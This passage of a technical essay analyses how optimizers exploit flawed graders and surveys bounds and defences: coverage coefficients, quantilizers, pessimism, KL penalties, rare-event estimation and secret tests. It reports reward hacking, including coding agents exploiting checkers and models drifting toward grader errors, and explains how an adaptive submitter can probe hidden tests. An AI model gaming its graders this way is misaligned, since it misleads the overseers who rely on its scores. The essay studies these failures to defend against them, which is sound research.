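*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research organisation FAR AI, separates an agent's ability to exploit a grader from its incentive to do so. It considers a main AI system that developers align with the help of a second learned system, which it calls the helper. The helper may, for example, score the main system's answers, in which case it is a grader. FAR AI rates several approaches to alignment on how far the main system could exploit the helper:

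| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what people want from their feedback or behaviour | Medium | High | High |
| Helping people judge difficult work, for example through debates between AI systems | Medium | High | High |
| Learning to imitate examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Learning to imitate a person who has AI assistance, in repeated rounds | High | Low | Medium |
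| Auditing the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings are subjective, as FAR AI acknowledges, so they are not evidence that exploitation occurs at these rates, but they help locate the disagreement over step 4. The two approaches rated high for overall risk are the two rated high for incentive, and both can use the helper's judgements as a training signal. Repeated imitation has the highest rating for ability, yet FAR AI rates its overall risk as only medium because the incentive is low. A system that learns to match examples gains nothing from outputs that are not in the examples, even if a grader would overrate them.

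This supports DragonGod's critics when the system trains on the grader's score, and their opponents when the score has little influence on training. It also suggests that a designer can reduce the pressure on a grader without making it more accurate, for example by relying more on imitation. But imitation may not take a system far beyond the examples. The planning-module reply expressed doubt that any design could exceed human performance without searching for errors in its own value function, and said that finding such a design would be an important advance.

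FAR AI is less worried about weaknesses in the main system than in the helper. A main system with the right goals is not necessarily dangerous just because someone could fool it, but a weakness in the helper can affect which goals the main system acquires.

A strong incentive need not lead to lasting exploitation if people keep rating new outputs. When the system finds an output that its grader overrates, people may rate that output too, and their ratings then correct the grader. If this works, a more robust grader mainly reduces the number of rounds of correction needed. But it works only if people don't overrate the output too. Correction therefore works better for a patch that fails as soon as somebody runs it than for one with a hidden fault that reviewers miss.

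### What the behaviour of trained systems reveals

The experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* leave little doubt that training can move a model towards a grader's errors without anyone telling it to exploit them. These results support step 3 for reinforcement learning, but they can occur without a model that looks for errors. Reinforcement makes high-scoring outputs more common, so the rate of undeserved credit will rise if outputs that earn it are easier to produce than good ones. In the digit task of Moya and colleagues, the model did not have to discover the grader's error or know that it existed, because its demonstrations already included wrong answers that the grader would accept.

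The sliding robot that Krakovna and colleagues describe is evidence that a system can discover and exploit errors people have not shown it. But the robot did not need any concept of a grader or of what its designers wanted, so the case is evidence about search rather than motives.

The runs that Bercovich and colleagues collected show that coding agents can adapt to a particular checker and exploit it. They are weak evidence about whether the agents would choose to do so, because the agents had instructions to look for exploits, which explain the behaviour equally well.

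Telling an agent about a particular error in the grader could help separate some of these explanations. Suppose the maintainer mentions that the tests never use an empty list, without saying what to do about it. An agent that values working software should take extra care with empty lists and so fail on them less often. An agent that wants only a high score has no reason to handle them and may save effort by ignoring them. An agent that merely repeats habits that earned rewards in training may not change at all. The information test measures whether failures increase when an agent knows more about the grader, but a decrease would be just as informative.

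This experiment is more reliable when an agent does badly. An agent that knows about the gap and leaves empty lists broken, though it could easily have handled them, probably does not care much about working software. An agent that repairs them may value working software, or it may only want a high score and suspect that the maintainer will check.

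## Bounds for states far from the tested distribution

When a maintainer takes the best of N drafts from a fixed model, the selection doesn't change what the model writes, and it makes any given draft at most N times as likely to reach the maintainer as it would be if the model wrote only one. So if faulty drafts that pass every test are rare enough to begin with, they stay fairly rare after selection. A guarantee against extremal Goodhart can rest on this bound, and the maintainer doesn't need to know the model's goals to use it.

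### The density ratio

Let P be the base distribution and P_opt the distribution of outputs after optimization. The *density ratio* of a state s is

r(s) = P_opt(s) / P(s).

Suppose r(s) ≤ C for every state. Adding up the probabilities of the states in the failure set F gives

P_opt(F) = Σ r(s) · P(s) ≤ C · Σ P(s) = C · P(F).

This is the simplest *coverage bound*. It holds however heavy-tailed the proxy's errors are, and whether or not they depend on the goal. The same step works for any nonnegative loss, so the expected loss after optimization is at most C times the expected loss under P.

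For best-of-N, C = N, because a state s can win only if at least one of the N draws is s, which has probability at most N · P(s).

A *quantilizer* picks at random from the fraction q of the base distribution with the highest M. It multiplies the probability of every state in that fraction by 1/q and gives all others zero probability, so C = 1/q. A maintainer who can't rank every possible patch can draw N patches and pick at random among the k with the highest M. Each of the N draws has at most a 1/k chance of being picked, so the density ratio is at most N/k.

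Suppose the base failure probability is one in a million. With N = 10,000, the chance of picking a failure is at most 10,000 × 0.000001, or 1 percent. A quantilizer with q = 1/10,000 has the same guarantee. In the worst case, every state in F outranks all the others, and best-of-10,000 picks a failure 0.995 percent of the time, so the bound is almost exact. The bound is looser when good states score as well as bad ones. In the earlier invented example, where 1 draft in 100 was wrong but passed, the bound for N = 100 is 100 percent, while the actual rate was 32 percent.

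For the same C, a quantilizer achieves a higher average proxy value than best-of-N. The winner of best-of-100 outranks 99.0 percent of the base distribution on average, while a random pick from the top 1 percent outranks 99.5 percent. No process with the same cap can achieve a higher average, because a quantilizer gives the highest-ranked states as much probability as the cap allows. But a quantilizer takes more computation, since picking from the top 1 percent with any precision requires many more than 100 drafts.

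A designer can also use the bound to decide how much optimization the evidence supports. In the earlier example, experts reviewed 300 drafts without finding a failure, which put P(F) below 1 percent. A designer who can tolerate failures in 10 percent of cases can use N = 10. To justify N = 10,000 with a tolerance of 1 percent, the experts would have to review about 3 million drafts without finding a failure.

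### The coverage coefficient

A cap on the density ratio of every state is strict, because a process could break it by making one harmless state a million times more likely, even if it produced that state only once in a billion outputs. A second bound uses an average of the ratio instead.

Let X = M − G be the proxy's error, and let δ² be the average of X² under P. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the averages of the squares, gives

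E_opt|X| = E_P[r · |X|] ≤ √(E_P[r²] · E_P[X²]) = √(K · δ²).

Here K = E_P[r²] = E_opt[r] is the *coverage coefficient*, the average density ratio over the outputs of the optimized process. K is 1 if optimization changes nothing, and it never exceeds C. For a quantilizer, K is 1/q. For best-of-N without ties, it is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2 for large N.

With K = 16 and δ² = 0.01, the expected error is at most √0.16 = 0.4. A quantilizer that picks from the top sixteenth has K = 16, and best-of-32 has roughly the same K. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.4 could make the proxy nearly useless, although its typical error under P is only 0.1.

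Nobody can tighten this bound without further assumptions. Suppose the base distribution has 16 equally likely groups of outputs. The proxy is exact in 15 of them and off by 0.4 in the other, so δ² = 0.16/16 = 0.01. A process that produces only outputs from that group has K = 16 and an average error of exactly 0.4.

The same inequality limits the failure probability to √(K · P(F)). If K = 16 and P(F) is one in a million, the limit is 0.4 percent. Capping every state's ratio at C = 16 would lower the limit to 0.0016 percent, so the stricter requirement gives a much tighter bound when failures are rare.

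### A limit for every selection rule

Huang and colleagues prove a bound in the other direction, for a designer who can draw outputs from P and see their probabilities and their values of M. They compare the designer's results with those of a *comparator*, a hypothetical process that does well on the goal and has a coverage coefficient of at most K*. For any selection rule and any K* from 16 up to the largest coefficient possible, there is some combination of goal, proxy and comparator for which the rule falls short of the comparator by at least

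¼ · √(K* · δ²)

in expected G. With K* = 16 and δ² = 0.01, that is 0.1. More computation does not help, because the obstacle is missing information.

For example, suppose M is 0.5 in all 16 groups and G is also 0.5, except in one group where it is 0.9. The comparator produces only outputs from the better group, so its coverage coefficient is 16. The designer sees the same score for every output and cannot tell which group is better. Averaged over the 16 possibilities, any rule picks the right group one time in 16 and falls short of the comparator by 0.375. This shortfall arises because the proxy fails to identify the better outputs, not because it overrates the others.

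The 0.4 and the 0.1 therefore bound different quantities and are not the two ends of a range. The upper bound limits how far M is from G on the outputs of the process that the designer actually runs, and it holds in every case. The lower bound measures how much G the designer misses relative to a comparator that they may never find, and it holds only in the hardest cases.

To bound the shortfall in G from above, a designer needs the coverage of both processes. Writing E_* for an average over the comparator's outputs, the shortfall is

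E_*[G] − E_opt[G] = (E_*[G] − E_*[M]) + (E_*[M] − E_opt[M]) + (E_opt[M] − E_opt[G]).

The proxy may score the comparator's outputs too low by up to √(K* · δ²) and the designer's too high by up to √(K · δ²). The middle difference is zero or negative if the designer's process does at least as well on M as the comparator. In that case, if K* and K are both 16 and δ² is 0.01, the total is at most 0.8.

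### Why best-of-N degrades and pessimism does not

For best-of-N with a goal between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues show that the shortfall is at most about

K*/N + √(N · δ²),

leaving out constants and a logarithm. K*/N is the cost of searching too little, since a small sample may contain nothing as good as the comparator's outputs. √(N · δ²) is the cost of searching too much, and it follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz bound because the coverage coefficient of best-of-N never exceeds N.

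Suppose K* = 16 and δ = 0.001. The sum is smallest at N ≈ 1,000, where it is about 0.048. Increasing N to a million raises it to 1, which makes the guarantee empty. Even at the best N, the sum is twelve times √(K* · δ²), which is 0.004. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of N removes this gap, because for every N there is a problem in which best-of-N falls short by roughly δ^(2/3), even though the comparator's coverage is good. A larger N makes good outputs easier to find but also allows a larger density ratio.

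For example, suppose one draft in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest score. Best-of-10 picks such a draft 1 percent of the time, and best-of-1,000 picks one 63 percent of the time. A rule whose density ratio never exceeds 10 picks one at most 1 percent of the time, no matter how many drafts there are.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is *chi-squared pessimism*. It follows almost directly from the coverage bound. For any β > 0,

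E_opt[G] ≥ E_opt[M] − √(K · δ²) ≥ E_opt[M] − ½βK − δ²/(2β).

The last step uses the fact that a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. The designer cannot maximize G, but can maximize this lower bound on it. Since δ² and β are fixed, that means maximizing the average of M minus a penalty proportional to K. Huang and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence as ½(K − 1), so their penalty of β times the divergence is equivalent.

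The best distribution multiplies the probability of each state by

max(0, (M(s) − m₀)/β),

where m₀ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight grows only linearly with M. If M lies between 0 and 1, the density ratio is at most 1 + 1/β. The algorithm draws N outputs to estimate m₀, then draws more and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. A larger N makes the approximation more accurate without raising the cap.

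Up to a constant, the shortfall is then at most √(K* · δ²) + βK* + δ²/β. With K* = 16, δ² = 0.01 and β = 0.025, each of the three terms is 0.4. Their sum matches the lower bound up to a constant, so no rule can have a substantially better guarantee of this kind. However, the best β depends on K* and δ, which a designer may not know. Performance can still fall as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level.

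### Win rates and the tail of the scores

Two papers from March 2026 dispute how much pessimism a designer needs. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* argues that average squared error is the wrong measure of a grader. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer scores highest. Many graders also learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, so an answer's true numerical value may be unclear.

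The paper therefore measures results by *win rate*, the probability that an output has a higher G than a random draft from P, with ties counting half. It measures the grader's error, e, by how often M and G disagree about which of two random drafts is better. Under these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The cases where it did poorly in Huang and colleagues' analysis depend on large differences in G among rare outputs, which barely affect win rate.

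Best-of-N can still fail when N is too large, because its density ratio keeps growing. The paper's remedy is to pick at random from the top 1/C of the base distribution, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/C. Up to a constant, its shortfall in win rate is at most

C · e + 1/N + D_C,

where D_C is the sum, over all states, of any probability that the comparator gives a state beyond C times its base probability. If the comparator's density ratio never exceeds 16, D_C is zero at C = 16. With e = 0.001 and a large N, the bound is then about 0.016. Drawing more samples can only improve it. The paper also constructs cases in which chi-squared pessimism does far worse than this rule on win rate.

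The choice of measure matters more than these results suggest for a designer who worries about the failure set, because a patch slightly worse than a typical draft and a patch that deletes the user's files both count as one loss. The paper shows that a small e does not guarantee a small shortfall in expected G. Its defence of best-of-N is convincing for choosing between acceptable answers, but much less convincing when a few outputs are disastrous.

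The other paper, *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), keeps expected G as its measure and varies the amount of pessimism. It assumes that, near the maximum score of 1, the share of a prompt's answers within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). With κ = 2, about 10 percent of answers score above 0.99, and with κ = 0.5, only 0.01 percent do. The paper calls a large κ a heavy tail and argues for pessimism in that case, and for bolder selection when κ is small, to find the few high-scoring answers.

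Their adaptive method estimates κ from the highest scores among the drafts for each prompt, then sets the penalty somewhere between chi-squared divergence and the milder Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions with N up to 1,024, best-of-N lost accuracy at large N with some graders, and chi-squared pessimism stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached higher accuracy than chi-squared pessimism and did not decline at large N.

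These experiments support the method better than the theory does. The theory covers only very large and very small values of κ. At κ = 100, about 95 percent of answers score above 0.99, so reweighting them hardly changes the distribution. The method also uses only the tail of M, not the tail of the error M − G. A reliable grader and an unreliable one could produce the same scores, and the method could not distinguish them. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 drafts and that scores with several peaks can distort it.

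### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

Developers who train a language model on a grader's scores usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base model. The divergence is the average of log r(s) over the optimized outputs, whereas the coverage coefficient is the average of r(s) itself. Suppose optimization makes some outputs a million times more likely, so that they appear once in 1,000 attempts. These outputs add 1,000 to the coverage coefficient but only about 0.014 to the KL divergence.

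Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this difference can make the penalty useless. If the proxy's scores under the base model have a heavy tail, some processes have an arbitrarily high average M and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the goal has a light tail and the heavy tail comes from the proxy's errors, the average G of these processes need not be higher than the base model's.

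The construction is simple. Choose a high score t and produce outputs that score above t with probability 10/t, leaving everything else as it was. Suppose the probability of a score above t under P is t^(−2.5). In each row of this table, the change raises the average score by more than 16:

| t | Share of outputs above t | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.83 | 1,000 |
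| 1,000 | 1% | 0.12 | 3,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0002 | 100,000 |

As t grows, the optimized process gets closer to the base model in KL divergence. It exploits the grader less often but gets a larger score each time. If the scores instead had an exponential tail, exceeding t with probability e^(−t), the KL divergence would stay near 10 and the penalty would work.

The coverage coefficient detects the change in the table, but if the exponent is 1.5 instead of 2.5, the coefficient falls towards 1 as t grows, so a chi-squared penalty also fails. The average squared error is then infinite, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives no finite bound. Capping the density ratio at C still works, because the expected error is at most C times its average under P, which is finite.

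The theorem proves that such processes exist but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence both grow during training, in which case G may grow as well. They also prove that if the error and the goal are independent and both have light tails, and the goal has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes G grow without limit. Light tails are not enough without independence. In the earlier example of a grader whose wrong answers had more variable scores than its correct ones, all the tails were light, but strong selection still favoured wrong answers.

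To find out which kind of tail real graders have, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens left the kind of tail unclear. The researchers then searched for texts with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never write it. Producing it 1 percent of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 and add 13.35 to the KL divergence, so a KL penalty would easily outweigh the gain.

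This is fairly good evidence that these two graders do not have the heavy tails that the theorem requires. It is weaker evidence about their errors, because the tests measured M and not M − G. It also covers only two graders, which are now several years old. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded proxy removes the problem altogether. For example, a test suite's score cannot exceed 1, so no patch can score high enough to make up for being very rare.

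Even when scores are bounded, a KL penalty can be too weak. Optimizing under it multiplies each probability by a factor proportional to e^(M/β). If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.025, the density ratio can reach e^40, or about 2 × 10^17. Chi-squared pessimism keeps the ratio below 41 at the same β.

### Stopping before the goal can fall

Early stopping limits how far an optimizer moves, and it does so without density ratios. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues study agents in small environments with finitely many states and actions in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They describe an agent's behaviour by a list of numbers, one for each pair of state and action. Each number records how often the agent takes that action in that state, with later steps counting less. The agent's total reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. The goal and the proxy are therefore two directions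 in the same space, and the angle between them measures how much they differ.

At first, an optimizer can move straight in the direction of M. If the angle between M and G is below 90 degrees, G rises too. But an agent's possible behaviours are limited, and they form a region with flat sides. When the optimizer reaches a side, it has to move along it, which may lower G. The edge of the ball in the earlier example has the same effect.

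Suppose the designer knows that the angle between G and M is at most θ. If a step makes an angle φ with the direction of M, it could make an angle of up to φ + θ with the direction of G. G may then fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently when cos φ < sin θ. The designer can observe cos φ, because it is the gain in M per unit of distance divided by the gain per unit from moving straight in the direction of M. The optimizer therefore stops when this ratio drops below sin θ. With θ = 30 degrees, it stops when the gain in M per unit of distance drops below half its maximum.

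In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, G rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops as soon as any goal within the angle θ could fall, although most of those goals would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

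The guarantee depends on θ being large enough. If the true angle is greater than θ, the agent may do as badly as one that never stops early. If θ is too large, the agent only stops sooner than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from the way the proxy was learned. The rule also requires the frequencies of all states and actions, which are easy to compute in a small grid but hard to estimate for a language model. The rule works best where a fall in G would be much worse than a missed gain.

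### Failures too rare to sample

The coverage bound is only as accurate as the estimate of P(F), and a sample of 10,000 drafts can hardly distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion. Wu and Hilton (2024) call this problem *low probability estimation* and test methods for it in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

The experiments used language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. The task was to estimate how often a random input makes the model output a particular token. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured using more than 4 billion samples. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

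One family of methods uses *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a different distribution Q that makes the rare output common and corrects for this by multiplying each hit by the density ratio P(s)/Q(s). If Q makes an input 1,000 times more likely than P does, a hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. The estimate is unbiased in principle, but it is zero if none of the sampled inputs produce the output.

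The other family, *activation extrapolation*, fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output, so it doesn't need to find an example. One method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if they were independent. This turns 65,000 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was generally more accurate, and that both families did better than ordinary sampling.

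Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, explain some of the errors. Importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens. Recombining activations tends to overestimate the probability, because uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. Their method breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if a tenth of the samples that reach each of six thresholds pass it, the final probability is one in a million. At each threshold, the method discards the samples that fall short, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly.

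When over- and underestimates counted about equally, this method was more accurate than the recombining method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the recombining method could do better, because its errors were mostly overestimates. Overestimates are safer for a coverage bound, because if the true P(F) is ten times the estimate, a guarantee of 1 percent is really one of 10 percent.

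*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small evaluation to a large deployment. For each query in the evaluation, it measures how likely the model is to produce the unwanted behaviour. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest values, on a suitable scale, and extends it to predict the worst query among a million. Because the forecast uses only ten values, it is sensitive to which queries are in the evaluation. It also assumes that the pattern continues far beyond the observed queries, so a change in regime would make the forecast fail, just as it makes a proxy fail.

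None of these methods yet provides a reliable P(F) for software patches. A computer can instantly check whether a model has output a given token, but recognizing a patch in F requires a judgement about G. The estimates also have no firm upper limits, so a designer who uses one in the coverage bound gets a reasoned estimate of the risk after selection rather than a proof.

### Conditions for using the bound

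The bound gives no protection against a state s that P never produces, because if P(s) = 0 and the optimized process produces s, no finite C limits the density ratio. Language models give nearly every text some tiny probability, so in practice the problem is an enormous C. If training made the chat model write Kwa and colleagues' best-scoring text 1 percent of the time, the density ratio of that text would be about 10^580, and no test of ordinary outputs could reveal how the grader scores it.

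The designer must also enforce the cap. With best-of-N, this only requires counting the draws. Reinforcement learning has no such automatic limit, but a designer who can compute the probability of an output under both the base model and the trained model can calculate r(s) for that output. Splitting F into states with a ratio of at most C and states with a higher one gives

P_opt(F) ≤ C · P(F) + P_opt(r > C).

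The designer can estimate the last term by ordinary sampling. Suppose P(F) is one in a million and none of 3,000 outputs from the trained model has a ratio above C = 10,000. Then, with about 95 percent confidence, P_opt(r > C) is below 0.1 percent and the failure probability is at most 1.1 percent. The designer can instead replace every output whose ratio exceeds C with a fresh draft from P, which guarantees a ratio of at most C + 1.

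These bounds hold only if P is the distribution that the designer tested. A new version of the model or a different prompt can change how often failures occur, even before any selection. Hidden selection causes a similar problem. When the contractor chooses one of 1,000 drafts to submit, that choice can already produce a density ratio of up to 1,000, so a maintainer who assumes C = 1 may underestimate the risk by a factor of up to 1,000.

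## Robustness guarantees against an adaptive opponent

A low failure rate P(F) under the base distribution P does not protect against someone who chooses what to submit. It only makes them search longer for a failure. Suppose a grader wrongly passes one draft in a million, and ten million submissions arrive. A contractor who submits drafts as the model writes them gets about ten worthless patches accepted. A contractor who recognizes the first worthless patch that passes, after about a million submissions, and uses the same trick in every later one gets about nine million accepted.

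*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out that an opponent who finds a single input that a classifier misjudges can repeat it. The density ratio of the contractor's trick can approach a million, so the coverage bound allows a failure rate of up to 100 percent. A guarantee against adversarial Goodhart has to hold for every strategy the opponent could use, however rarely the base model would produce the same outputs.

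### Specifying the opponent

A claim that a grader is robust means little until the designer states what kind of opponent it can withstand. The designer needs to specify the opponent's aim, what it knows about the grader, what moves it can make and how many tries it gets.

The opponent may aim for a high M without regard to G, or for the lowest possible G. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* divides the opponent's knowledge into three levels. A *black-box* opponent has only a general idea of how the grader might work, a *gray-box* opponent can run the grader on inputs of its choice, and a *white-box* opponent also has the grader's code and internal parameters. The opponent might be allowed to submit any text, or only patches that leave certain files unchanged. It need not be clever, since FAR AI notes that in practice it might be stochastic gradient descent, the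 standard procedure for training neural networks.

An opponent's knowledge can matter more than its number of tries. Suppose a hidden test compares a program's output with 20 yes-or-no answers. If the grader reports only whether all 20 are right, a contractor who guesses needs about half a million tries on average. If it reports how many are right, 21 tries are enough, because the contractor can change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises.

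A strategy σ is a rule that picks the next submission from everything the opponent has seen so far. Let Σ be the set of all strategies that fit the description. The worst-case guarantee is then

for every σ in Σ: Pr(the grader accepts a state in F) ≤ α.

The probability covers only random choices, such as which tests the designer keeps secret. With a proof, α is zero. But the guarantee may fail if the opponent has even one move, piece of knowledge or attempt that the description left out.

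### The property an indifferent optimizer requires

An optimizer without malice wants a high M and doesn't care about G. Suppose it stops at any state with M(s) ≥ c. Its aim does not favour one passing state over another, so a designer who knows nothing else about it cannot rule any of them out. If R is the set of states it can reach and g is the lowest acceptable value of the goal, the designer needs this property:

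for every s in R: if M(s) ≥ c, then G(s) ≥ g.

The property requires every accepted state to be acceptable, but the grader may reject good states. This is much easier to achieve than scoring every state accurately. A grader that rejects everything has the property, so the designer must also check that enough good states pass.

An attacker who wants the lowest G picks the worst state that passes. If the property holds for everything the attacker can build, that state is still acceptable. For a pass-or-fail grader, then, the same property protects against indifference and malice. The difference appears when the designer knows more about how the optimizer chooses. Suppose three patches are available and g is 5:

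| Patch | Hours of work | G | Old tests | Stricter tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full repair | 8 | 10 | Pass | Pass |
| Special case for the tested inputs | 1 | 0 | Pass | Fail |
| Full repair with a hidden fault that deletes files | 10 | −100 | Pass | Pass |

An optimizer that wants to pass with the least work submits the special case under the old tests and the full repair under the stricter ones. The attacker submits the patch with the hidden fault under both sets of tests. The stricter tests lack the one-sided property, but they are good enough for the first optimizer because adding the hidden fault would take two extra hours and bring it no benefit.

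A designer can sometimes manage with less than the full property, but only by relying on a fact about the optimizer, in this case that it avoids unnecessary work. An optimizer with plenty of time might submit the hidden fault by chance. If scores are graded instead of pass or fail, a designer facing a reliable maximizer of M needs only the highest-scoring states to be good, whereas an attacker can use any state above the threshold.

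### Proofs and certificates

The most direct way to get the property is to accept only patches that come with a machine-checked proof, as in the work of Ma and colleagues on the Matplotlib bug. It is safe to let an opponent write both the patch and its proof, because a sound checker rejects every invalid proof, no matter who wrote it or how many times they try. F then contains only patches that satisfy the specification but not the goal. An adaptive opponent will search for these patches, so a gap in the specification that would rarely matter with honest programmers becomes the obvious target.

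Nobody can formally specify an offensive image or a helpful answer. For such tasks, researchers have worked on *certified robustness*, which covers only small changes to a given input. A certificate proves that the grader's verdict is the same for an input x and every input within a distance ρ of it. One way to obtain a certificate is to limit how fast the score can change. Suppose a grader accepts scores above 0.5, and its score changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. If x scores 0.2, no input within a distance of 3 can pass.

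A robustness guarantee weakens as the opponent is allowed larger changes. Results that FAR AI collected in early 2023 for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, illustrate this, though they are now old. One of the best certified methods gave provably stable and correct answers for 77.8 percent of images at a small perturbation size, and for 54.6 percent at three times that size, where people still could not see the change. The best ordinary classifier of the time got 91.0 percent right on unmodified images.

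The certificate is also only about M, so it yields the one-sided property near x only if G stays acceptable there too. That assumption is reasonable for photographs, since an invisible change does not turn a cat into a dog, but it is false for software, where replacing "<" with ">" can ruin a correct patch. A grader whose verdict provably stays the same under every one-character edit must therefore misjudge some patches.

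Opponents need not stay within the certified distance. Goldwasser and colleagues cite spammers who got explicit images past detectors by laying a large, plainly visible coloured rectangle over them. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes a long cycle in which each defence answers a particular attack and a new attack then defeats it. A certificate permanently rules out one kind of attack, which is more than most defences achieve, but an attacker needs only one kind that it does not cover.

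### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that to guarantee anything against an opponent who may submit any input, a learned classifier must be allowed to abstain and must have access to the new inputs before judging them. It needs to abstain because the training examples may provide no information about an input far from them. It needs the new inputs because each instance of a repeated error can look normal by itself, so the error is detectable only through its repetition.

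Goldwasser and colleagues give an algorithm for this setting. Let G(x) be 1 if x is acceptable and 0 if not, and let M(x) be the grader's prediction of G(x). The grader learns M from n labelled examples drawn from P. The opponent then picks n new inputs, knowing P, G, M and the training examples. The grader sees the whole batch without labels and decides which inputs to judge.

To decide where to abstain, the grader searches for a rule that agrees with M on almost all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. The training data doesn't show which rule is right on the inputs where they disagree, so the grader abstains on those. It repeats the search until no such rule is left. Suppose the opponent fills a twentieth of the batch with copies of one input that M misjudges. The correct rule agrees with M on nearly all the training data and disagrees with it on every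 copy, so the search can find that rule, or another like it, and the copies go to a human reviewer.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how flexible the rules are. Their *VC dimension*, v, is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line, v is 2. When the new inputs come from any distribution Q, the share of them that the grader misjudges plus the share of ordinary inputs it abstains on is, with high probability, at most about

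√(v/n),

leaving out constants and logarithms. With v = 2 and n = 20,000, that is 1 percent. If the new inputs also came from P, a standard bound would give v/n, or 0.01 percent. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable. They obtain similar bounds when the opponent chooses each input individually.

This guarantee holds against an opponent with full knowledge and unlimited computing power, but only under several conditions. G must not change between training and use, and the class of rules must contain G or a close approximation to it. If the best rule in the class errs on 1 percent of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections much below 10 percent. The inputs must also arrive in batches. If an opponent submits them one at a time and the grader must answer each immediately, no algorithm can learn even intervals on a line with both few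 errors and few rejections.

The guarantee also limits the rate of errors without ruling them out. At an error rate of 1 percent, 200 of 20,000 inputs could still get through, which is tolerable for spam but not for patches that delete files. Nor does the guarantee set an absolute limit on how many new inputs the grader rejects. An indifferent optimizer gains nothing from a rejection, but an attacker who wants to delay a project may succeed if every unusual patch has to wait for a human.

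### Reusing secret tests

When a maintainer tests patches on a secret sample of users' inputs, each reply reveals something about the sample that the contractor can use in the next submission. FAR AI describes a mild form of this problem, in which developers use an evaluation to decide whether to stop a training run or change its settings. Doing so puts some optimization pressure on the evaluation, much as researchers come to overfit a test set.

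A simple counting argument limits how much a test on secret inputs is likely to overstate a program's success rate. Let G be the share of all users' inputs on which a program works, and M the share of n secret inputs, drawn at random, on which it works. For a single program chosen without knowledge of the sample, the probability that M exceeds G by 0.05 or more is at most e^(−0.005n), which is about 5 percent when n is 600. For 1,000 programs chosen in advance, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most 1,000 times that bound, so about 2,000 inputs are enough to keep it to 5 percent.

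An adaptive contractor's programs depend on the replies. But any fixed strategy can lead only to as many different programs as there are possible sequences of replies, so the designer can count all of them and apply the same bound. For 1,000 submissions, this gives the following sample sizes:

| What the maintainer does | Secret inputs that suffice |
|---|---|
| Says only "fail" until the first pass, then stops | 2,000 |
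| Reports the best score so far, rounded down to a multiple of 5 percent | 21,000 |
| Reports every score to the nearest percent | 920,000 |
| Draws a fresh sample for every submission | 2,000 each, or 2 million in total |

The number in the top row is small because every reply is "fail" until the job ends, so the contractor could have written the whole list of submissions beforehand. Coarse replies have a similar effect, because most submissions don't change the reported best score. With coarse replies, the maintainer can reuse one sample about a hundredth the size of the total that fresh samples would require.

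The argument holds for every strategy, however intelligent the contractor is, as long as the contractor learns about the sample only from the replies. If a file leaks, the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also covers only sampling errors. If the tests accept output that only looks correct, M measures the wrong thing on every input, and a larger sample can't correct that.

### Secret and simple proxies

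Secrecy is also the more practical of the two defences that *Goodhart Taxonomy* offers against adversarial Goodhart. For example, an employer might not tell employees which measures determine their bonuses. Garrabrant expects this to work only against opponents who are not superintelligent. FAR AI doubts it would work even against less capable ones, since human researchers have carried out many attacks without access to the target system. This criticism applies less to the bound on secret tests, because the designer draws the sample at random. Knowing how people generally write graders helps an opponent guess a rule, but not which inputs were drawn.

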